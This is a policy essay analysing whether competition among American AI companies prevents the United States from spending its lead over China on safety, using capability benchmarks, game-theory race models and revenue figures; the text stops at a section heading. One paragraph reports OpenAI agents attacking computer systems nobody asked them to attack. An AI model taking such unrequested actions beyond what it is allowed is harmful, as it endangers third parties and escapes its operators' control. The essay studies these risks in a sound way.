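# Competition among American AI companies as an obstacle to spending a national lead

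## What would it mean to spend a national AI lead?

A national lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the length of time by which a country's best AI developer is ahead of the best developer in a rival country. The two countries are usually the United States, which has the strongest models, and China, whose developers are the closest behind. Some people in the American industry argue that a country comfortably ahead can slow down for a while and use the time to make its systems safe. Spending the lead means accepting a smaller lead in exchange for more time for safety work, testing or public decision-making.

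### The argument that a lead buys time

The argument's best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He laid it out in early 2025 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. If the United States and China are about even, he said, both will rationally keep pushing because the technology has so much economic and military value. Anyone who proposes an American safety law is then told that China will jump ahead, an objection Amodei thought correct. His solution was export controls on advanced chips, which widen the American lead by slowing China. With a two-year lead, the United States could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead, though he added that the plan might not work.

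A year later, in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that chip controls would give democratic countries a buffer they could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. In May his company, Anthropic, published *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. It says tighter controls could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months and give democracies "critical breathing room" to set the rules for advanced AI. The paper adds that a thin lead is bad for safety because, when a rival is close behind, companies feel pressure to release models before taking prudent precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

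There is a tension in this, since spending a lead requires first building one. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), Senate subcommittee testimony by Anthropic's head of national security, urged the United States and its allies to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Others in the industry have used the race with China to argue against safety rules altogether. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War", and how the investor Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI in an essay opposing safety regulation. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Amodei's essay leaned the same way, reading it as a commitment to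 racing that ruled out most forms of restraint.

Some critics doubt that there is a durable lead to spend. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. Weapons research has historically given one power a temporary edge before others copied its work, and software is easier to copy than weapons. If that is right, the lead will disappear whether or not anyone uses it. This weakens the case for keeping a lead more than the case for spending it, but it also means nobody should count on having a two-year lead.

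### What the time would be for

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was asking for a slowdown. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The second was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. Better models speed up the research that produces the next models, so progress can become too fast for people to understand what they are building. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly for this reason.

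He asked for pacing, which means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve without stopping development. A pause is a stronger measure that temporarily stops the training or release of models above some level. The phrase "pace the frontier" comes from a statement by about 1,300 employees of AI companies, which Clark reported in his newsletter. It asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, defines pacing more concretely. Developers would run their research below its maximum speed, for example under a cap on the computing power they devote to it, and would keep selling their existing models.

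Most of the time gained would go into alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have done little for this research, because that year's models were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, however, do misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

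Time would also go into testing. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that outside experts test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block the release of any model that failed.

Parrack adds security. A lead is nearly worthless if another state can steal the trained model or the methods behind it overnight, and the companies are not on track to keep out a determined government. Finally, Amodei wants the public to have time to deliberate about how society uses the technology, which is the hardest of the four to schedule.

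Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment (quoted in PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). This is one executive's judgement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that the concern is sincere but notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and that his proposals would all benefit Anthropic. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf writes. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, also supports slowing down. In a passage quoted by Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer.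 He hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had shared safety standards, but did not estimate how long that would take.

A year or two is also more than the United States seems to have. In a May paper, Anthropic put the existing lead over China at "at least several months". The time would therefore have to come from a lead enlarged by export controls, a slowdown that China joined, or some advantage other than the gap between the best models. Parrack argues for the last of these. He puts the American advantage in computing power (compute) at about nine to one. One leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which he converts, very roughly, into research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On those numbers, the United States could give up some of its research lead and still keep pace with China using a fraction of its own chips. He also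 thinks sprinting is slower than it looks, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

Ordinary safety rules, such as testing a model before release, would use up far less of the lead than pacing, where holding back the next model uses up months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold compute advantage and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. Most of the difficulty in spending a lead therefore concerns pacing and pauses.

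### The companies that hold it

Parrack's first objection to his own argument is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. American compute belongs to a handful of frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability) and their suppliers. In 2025 Amodei listed these developers as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and "perhaps Meta and xAI".

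Anthropic sells access to Claude, mostly to businesses. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The same prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The company went public in November, raising $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion in the largest IPO ever, according to Landymore (2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

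OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gets its money from subscriptions, business customers, a growing advertising business and investors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that it was seeking funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Landymore puts its latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion and reports that sales have barely grown since. OpenAI plans its own listing for 2027. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a memo by the company's president, Greg Brockman, made "time-discounted revenue" its guiding measure before the listing. This measure values a dollar now more than a dollar later, so any delay counts as a loss.

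Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their very large advertising businesses, and Google also rents out computing power. xAI, which makes the Grok models, belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX has raised money on the stock market, and *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora, 2026) called its trading debut a record.

All five depend on a short chain of suppliers. Nvidia and AMD design AI chips, and Google and Amazon design their own. Most of the manufacturing happens in Taiwan, chiefly at TSMC, and the most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Developers without enough data centres of their own rent them. Rijo reports that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also resell Anthropic's models. Google also competes with Anthropic.

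### A lead in several hands

Amodei writes of a buffer that "democratic countries" can spend, which implicitly assumes that somebody controls the lead. In practice, each company controls only its own schedule and watches its company lead, the time by which it is ahead of its nearest competitor in any country, including its own.

Suppose three American companies, A, B and C, are 12, 10 and 7 months ahead of the best Chinese developer. The national lead is the largest of the three, 12 months, and A's company lead, its margin over B, is 2 months. If A alone spends six months on safety, it drops to 6 months ahead of China and becomes last of the three. B is still 10 months ahead, so the national lead shrinks by only 2 months. The pause also delays the arrival of a more powerful model by only two months, because B then reaches A's old position. For the country to spend six months of its lead on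 safety, A must give up 6 months, B 4 and C 1, so every company within six months of the leader has to take part.

Competition among American AI companies is a collective action problem, in which all would gain from cooperating but each gains by defecting. The companies lack a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes breaking a promise so that others can rely on it. Amodei thought the law could serve as one. He told ChinaTalk that Western companies "can all be brought under the same law", so that each could take precautions knowing that the others must as well. He saw no such mechanism between the United States and China. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he again relied on a "common legal framework" of industry standards and regulation to manage the race among companies. Earlier in the essay he called legislation the only solution, because commercial competition would make it ever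 harder to concentrate on safety. He recognized the obstacle, but his solution depended on a law that did not yet exist, and he conceded that American policymakers had largely rejected even the modest measures Anthropic had proposed.

Without such a law, the companies could try to agree among themselves, but they would face antitrust law, which is the law against agreements and conduct that restrain competition. The main US statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. A promise among rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel whatever its motive, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need the government's support.

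A single company can also give away part of the lead without improving safety, by releasing an open-weight model. Anyone can download, run and modify such a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Chinese developers can study and build on it, and users can remove its safeguards. If the leading company released its best model this way, its competitors' restraint would achieve little.

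The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes", which means creating the ability to slow down before anyone is sure of needing it. A national lead gives a country room to slow down. But the decision to slow down is split among several American companies, which are racing one another as well as China. It is therefore unclear whether the country can spend a lead that its companies hold separately.

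## How far apart are the American companies, and how far behind is China?

Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level. China's best public models were probably four to six months behind the best American ones in the summer of 2026, though different measures of the gap range from a few weeks to eight months. All these figures come from tests of models that outsiders can use, so they don't cover unreleased models.

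### The distance between the American companies

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a statistical method from exam marking, which estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is by finding the values that best predict all the results together. This puts models on one scale even if nobody has run them all on the same tests. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, which gives a rough way to convert points into time.

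In Epoch's data from 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7. That gap equals about three weeks of progress at the usual pace and is much smaller than the margin of error on either score. The other three American developers were well behind, with 157.1 points for Google's best listed model, 156.2 for xAI's and 155.2 for Meta's. Google's model was released about five months after another model first beat its score, and xAI's and Meta's about six months after.

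First place is also a poor guide to who will lead next. Thirteen models have set a new record on the index since September 2024, ten of them from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. Google's two leads lasted 16 and 23 days. Because progress comes in jumps, a company that is two months ahead today can be second tomorrow, and it usually cannot know when its rival's next model is due.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, publishes a different index. In its early September ranking, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 points. Meta came third among the companies with 48 points, two fewer than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three months before. The two indexes have the same top two but differ on third place. Google has since moved on to its Gemini 4 models, which Artificial Analysis was testing in November, so the order below the top two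 may well have changed.

Small gaps on such an index mean little. In July, Artificial Analysis scored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within one point of Claude Fable 5. After it updated one test and added another in September, the same two models were three points apart.

### The distance to China

Four sources have estimated the gaps in months or published scores that can be converted into months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), runs Chinese models on its own servers and compares them with American ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has done the same for cyberattack skills. Epoch's index covers models from both countries. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), calculates the gap on both Epoch's index and Artificial Analysis's.

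| Estimate | Chinese model | Months behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | about 8 |
| CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | about 6 |
| UK AISI, cyber skills only | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI's scores | Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, on the Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Part of the spread is real, since each of these Chinese models was better than the one before. The rest comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, its V4 Pro looked only two months behind. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some with private questions, so that developers could not train on them. It estimates each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ by finding the values that best fit the results, taking the chance of success to be 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). On the resulting scale,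 GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, which means that GPT-5.5 had about fourteen times the odds of solving a given task. On PortBench, a private programming test, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%. On a public set of competition mathematics, the scores were 100% and 97%.

Kimi K3 makes it hard to judge how far behind China is. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its first place in a test of building web pages. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of six to eight months was wrong. But scaling01 points out that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis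 index, and that the index doesn't account for how hard each test is. He regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness.

On harder tasks Kimi K3 did much worse. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a second test, which involved turning known flaws in a browser engine into working attacks, the best American models took full control in about 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz thought the model was at least four months behind overall and guessed six, which seems about right on this evidence.

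Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which is close to useless for measuring a lead in time. Business Today (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March. That finding rests on scores from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers (Rogelberg, 2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that Bloomberg's research arm put the gap at 6% in June. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, in the state newspaper China Daily (2026), put it at 3%. Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index is also only about 3% below Claude Fable 5's, but the American companies took several months to gain that 3%.

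The gap between American and Chinese models has been narrowing. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four, in data that run to about the end of 2025. On cyber skills, UK AISI found that open-weight models from 2025 trailed by six to ten months, compared with four to seven months this summer. The gap may widen again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) says the lag could reach nine months because of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger one's outputs.

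### Models that nobody outside can test

Anthropic's staff had a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced it to a restricted group on 7 April, and the public got its close relative, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, three and a half months after the first internal use. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would have scored about 161 on Epoch's index. OpenAI led the public index for that whole period, with a best score below 159 for the first two months. It is quite possible that Anthropic was ahead the entire time, but OpenAI may also have had something better in-house, and no outsider could have known.

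Release delays distort the apparent American lead over China only if they differ between the two countries. If American and Chinese companies both wait three months before releasing a model, the gap between their public models is the true gap. scaling01 thinks American companies hold models back for longer, partly because they do more safety testing, which might add a month. He also suspected in July that they had finished much larger models but not released them because of legal uncertainty. Nobody has comparable information about Chinese companies' unreleased models.

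Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run, or how fast. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's computing power, so it could probably do more AI work even if Chinese models scored equally well.

All the figures in months given so far measure the time since the frontier was where China is now. Anyone deciding how long to pause needs to know instead how long China will take to reach the current frontier. scaling01 forecast that too, projecting that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview on 23 December 2026 and that Z.ai would do so on 31 December, eight and a half to nine months after Anthropic announced it. The error bars are wide, from late October to April in Z.ai's case, but the forward-looking gap was still considerably longer than the backward-looking one for China in the same month.

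### What a slowdown would cost

Suppose, for illustration, that the leading American company is 2 months ahead of the second and 8 months ahead of China, and that everyone advances at the same speed. Every gap in the table is in months of progress at that speed.

| Who slows down | Delay to the frontier | Leader's position against its US rival | US lead over China afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
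| The leader alone stops for 6 months | 2 months | 4 months behind | 6 months |
| All US companies stop for 6 months | 6 months | 2 months ahead | 2 months |
| All US companies run at half speed for 16 months | 8 months | 2 months ahead | none |

If the leading company stops and its rival doesn't, the rival soon overtakes it, as in the earlier example of companies A, B and C. By then the country has used hardly any of its lead.

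If the American companies stop together, the frontier stays where it is for the full 6 months, as the single company wanted, and the leader keeps its place. But China closes 6 months of its 8-month gap and draws level with the second American company.

If the American companies run at half speed, China gains half a month every month, so an 8-month lead lasts 16 months. The companies make 8 months of progress in that time, so they end up 8 months behind where they would have been, the same delay as if they had stopped completely for 8 months. In general, if they run at a fraction *s* of full speed, the lead lasts 8/(1 − *s*) months, and the total delay by the end is always 8 months. Slowing down instead of stopping spreads the lead over a longer stretch of development, which can be worthwhile because researchers get to study several generations of models and the companies can change their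 minds halfway.

Epoch's scores give a less favorable result. If the second company is three weeks behind the leader and China is five months behind, a six-month stop by the leader alone delays the frontier by three weeks. It leaves the leader more than five months behind its rival and about a month behind China. If the American companies all stop for six months, China ends up a month ahead of them.

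On those same scores, Anthropic and OpenAI hold nearly all of the national lead. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than the best listed models from Google, xAI and Meta, though the margins of error overlap. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped together, Google and Moonshot would catch up with them at roughly the same time, about five months later. The Artificial Analysis ranking puts Meta closer to the top two, so on that ranking three companies would have to agree to stop.

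### Where the example is too simple

The companies are improving at different rates. On scaling01's trend lines, Anthropic gains about 18 points a year on Epoch's index, or 25 counting Mythos Preview, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 each for OpenAI and Moonshot. If these rates lasted and Anthropic fell four months behind OpenAI, it could catch up in five to fifteen months. But trends fitted to a handful of models rarely last that long, and I would not expect a board of directors to rely on them.

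China's speed also depends on America's, because followers can see which approaches worked, and some of them distil the leaders' models by training on their outputs. Anthropic has traced distillation attempts to Chinese developers several times, though nobody knows how much they gained from it. If China could manage only half its normal pace without new American models to copy, a joint six-month stop by the American companies would shrink the lead by 3 months, to 5. I doubt China would slow that much at first. A follower that is 8 months behind still has 8 months of released models to learn from, so it would slow mostly when it had nearly caught up. China's progress also doesn't depend on one company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American ones, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, released 17 days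 after Kimi K3, came within a point of it on Epoch's index.

A lead of a given number of months is a larger lead in capability when models are improving faster. Before reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) arrived in late 2024, the top score on Epoch's index rose by 6 points a year, so a seven-month lead equaled 3.5 points. At the current rate of 14 points a year, a five-month lead equals nearly 6. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Kimi K3, writing that China is fewer months behind than it was, "but the months are denser now".

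The evaluation group METR measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. scaling01 estimates that this doubles about every four months on software tasks. An 8-month lead is therefore two doublings, which means the leader's models can handle tasks four times as long. If AI-accelerated research cut the doubling time to two months, the same 8 months would mean tasks sixteen times as long. The sums in the table would still hold, provided that everyone follows the same accelerating curve at different points. But if a company stopped alone for six months, its rival's models would then handle tasks four times as long as its own, compared with twice as long at today's pace.

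## Why would a company keep racing if it would prefer that everyone slowed down?

A company that slows down while its rivals race loses customers and makes the world little safer. If its rivals slow down, it could win the market by racing. So a company can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still keep racing.

### Two versions of the game

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between slowing down and racing. The payoffs below are made-up scores that reflect everything a company cares about, including profit and avoiding a disaster. A's payoff comes first.

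| | B slows down | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows down | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A races | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, must each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows down, A's payoff is 8 if it also slows down and 10 if it races. If B races, A's payoff is 2 if it slows down and 5 if it races. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 5 each, although they could have had 8 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because a company that fully believed its rival's promise to slow down would gain by breaking its own.

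The reward for racing alone might be 7 rather than 10 if the rival would notice within weeks and speed up again. A would then do better by slowing down if B slows down (8 against 7), but would still do better by racing if B races (5 against 2). Slowing down together is now stable, because neither company gains by racing alone, but racing together is also stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate but can each catch a hare alone.

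The outcome depends on whether A trusts B to slow down. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from slowing down and 7*p* + 5(1 − *p*) from racing. A does better by slowing down only if *p* is above 75%. In the first game, A does better by racing whatever the value of *p*.

The remedy depends on which game the companies are in. In a stag hunt, they mainly need evidence about one another, such as from outside inspection, and a way to slow down at the same time. In a prisoner's dilemma, something such as a legal penalty for racing has to change the payoffs.

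Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, and reports that the employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement blamed "intense competitive pressure". *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on game-theory scenarios, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. That division seems plausible, because a company that skips a safety test gains days or weeks on its rivals, while one that keeps training through a joint pause gains the whole length of the pause.

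Some companies may not want a slowdown. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race in which two players choose safe or unsafe development in every round. Each player earns 1 point a round if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe, so the only reason for both to choose safety is the risk of disaster that builds up over the race. Over the whole race, each player expects 59 points if both are always safe, and 68 points multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster if both are always unsafe. They are therefore better off safe only if the chance of disaster is above about 13%. That figure depends on made-up payoffs, but a company whose executives think the danger is small would likewise race even if it could set everyone's speed.

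Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely. The three authors were at OpenAI when they wrote it. Each condition corresponds to one number in the game:

- High trust: each company thinks the other will probably cooperate (a higher *p*).
- Shared upside: cooperating together pays well (the 8 goes up).
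- Low exposure: cooperating alone costs little (the 2 goes up).
- Low advantage: defecting alone gains little (the 10 or 7 goes down).
- Shared downside: defecting together is bad for everyone (the 5 goes down).

In the stag hunt, raising the payoff for slowing alone from 2 to 4 means A needs to be only 50% confident, rather than 75%, that the other company will slow down too. Lowering the payoff for racing together from 5 to 3 has the same effect. This is one reason public warnings about AI risk can make cooperation easier even if they bind nobody.

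Askell and her co-authors thought that close competition makes the problem worse, because each company has more to gain by defecting. By that reasoning, Anthropic and OpenAI would find it harder to slow down together, because they are nearly level. Cooperation is easier when companies face the same choice repeatedly, since one that cheats can expect the others to retaliate later. But if progress became so fast that a single lead decided the contest, the companies would effectively face the choice only once, with no later chance to retaliate.

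### Three models of the race

The payoff table treats caution as all or nothing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose how much safety to give up for speed. Their model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.
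- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, *s*.

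When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning when a rival would otherwise have won is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). If that value is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

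Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
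| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams mean more danger in every column, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. Surprisingly, information increases it. Teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, are the safest, because teams cut corners when they learn that they are weak or that a rival is close behind.

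When every team has full information, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A company that is months ahead of China but only three weeks ahead of its American rival therefore has almost no time to give to safety.

The model has a finish line, and each team decides only once. The result about information depends on this single decision, because a team that discovers a rival's progress can't respond to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time and reaches the opposite conclusion about secrecy.

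In their model, safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the better of the two firms' models gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each step in a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate α, and each step by its rival lowers them at a smaller rate β. What the firms do then depends on the effective hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster would strike if they raced:

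- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown and racing is an equilibrium.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh worked through an example with a hazard of 0.9, which is between them, where both outcomes are possible. If its rival keeps racing, a leader earns 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. Slowing down earns only 1.5% less, but a profit-maximizing firm would still race.

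So a rise in the danger could put the same companies in a different game, even if the law stays the same. In this model, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader has to wait for it, so the leader gives up its company lead before the joint slowdown starts.

Secrecy makes this harder. If rivals see a new model only when its developer deploys it, a firm can break the agreement and race unnoticed for the length of the delay, *L*, gaining an extra lead of *L*(1 − *g*). With *g* = 0.5, a delay of three and a half months, as with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, would give a cheating firm an extra lead of almost two months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to a company, who could shorten the delay. Their account of information fits the industry better than Armstrong's because AI companies release models every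 few months and can respond to each other's releases.

Neither model estimates how strong the pressure is. Gan (2026) tries to estimate it in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* for three equal companies during a "takeoff period", which runs from the first model that automates machine learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any company ruins all three. If they survive, they compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5.

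Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small. If one rule set the pace for all three companies, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough. A company deciding alone would require 8.3%. Ordinary impatience for profit accounts for 0.25 points of this, and another 0.5 arise because each company counts only its own share of the harm its speed could do. The remaining 7.5 come from the fear of losing the prize. The reduction a company deciding alone would require is 5.0% with two companies and 10.6% with four.

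On these numbers, racing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and 6% under a common rule. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%.

These figures describe a scenario, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that companies would race at the assumed speed. That nearly guarantees a large role for the prize. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, a company deciding alone wants a reduction of 1.7%, still about seven times what the common rule requires. The prize then explains a little under half of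 the extra risk from racing, averaged across two methods of calculation.

### What a month of delay costs

Gan leaves out the revenue that companies earn while they race. Anthropic has the most to lose, and its revenue can be estimated from its filings. Its run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled to a full year, was $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). In May, the company stated a run rate of $47 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

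1. A run rate of $81 billion is $6.75 billion a month.
2. Growth from $47 billion to $81 billion in five to six months is about 10% a month. Quarterly revenue gives a slightly higher rate. Euronews' *Anthropic revenue jumps 46% ahead of $2 trillion IPO bid* (2026) puts the latest quarter at $16.8 billion. The 46% must be a comparison with the previous quarter, because revenue was only $1.4 billion a year earlier, and it works out at 13% a month.
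3. Suppose a one-month delay to the next model pushes the whole growth curve back by a month. Anthropic then earns about $0.7 billion less in the first month, and the shortfall widens as revenue grows.
4. Over twelve months, the total shortfall equals the monthly revenue Anthropic would have reached by the end of the year minus its monthly revenue now. That is $14 billion if growth stays at 10% a month, or $5 billion if it drops to 5%.

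The lower figure may be more accurate. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026) cites a warning in the filing that growth may slow sharply. Some of the growth also comes from new customers for existing models, which Anthropic would keep selling. If only half of the growth depends on new models, the range is about $3 billion to $7 billion.

A month's delay would cost a company as valuable as Anthropic fairly little, and it has more to fear from losing its place. Even $14 billion is less than 1% of its valuation of about $1.5 trillion. If every company waited a month, that would be roughly the whole cost, and much of the money would still arrive later. A company that waited alone could also lose customers. Every tenth of its business that Anthropic lost for good would cost it $8 billion a year at the current run rate. By Gan's odds, a company that falls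 one month behind two level rivals also sees its chance of the prize drop from 33.3% to 31.7%, a loss of about $16 billion for every trillion dollars the prize is worth.

OpenAI's sales, by contrast, are barely growing, so the same calculation gives a small loss from delay. But a company with flat sales needs a better model more than a growing company does. OpenAI has already filed confidentially for its planned listing, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, and if it paused for long before listing, it would have to ask investors for money without a new product.

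A company also has to keep paying its bills during a pause. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. That averages roughly $9 billion a month, a third more than the company now takes in, though the payments probably start lower and rise. One contract, with SpaceX, reportedly costs $1.25 billion a month through 2029, according to The State of AI. Anthropic could use chips that aren't training a new model to serve customers instead. But it signed these contracts expecting to grow, so even a pause that lost it no customers would leave it short of money if growth stopped for long.

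Anthropic depends on outside capital. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company's losses have grown along with its revenue. PitchBook (2026) calculated before the listing that Anthropic had used $126.8 billion of capital without generating any free cash flow overall. It also noted that Amazon and Google are the company's largest investors as well as its largest commercial partners, so losing the confidence of either would hurt both Anthropic's funding and its business.

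### Staff and shareholders

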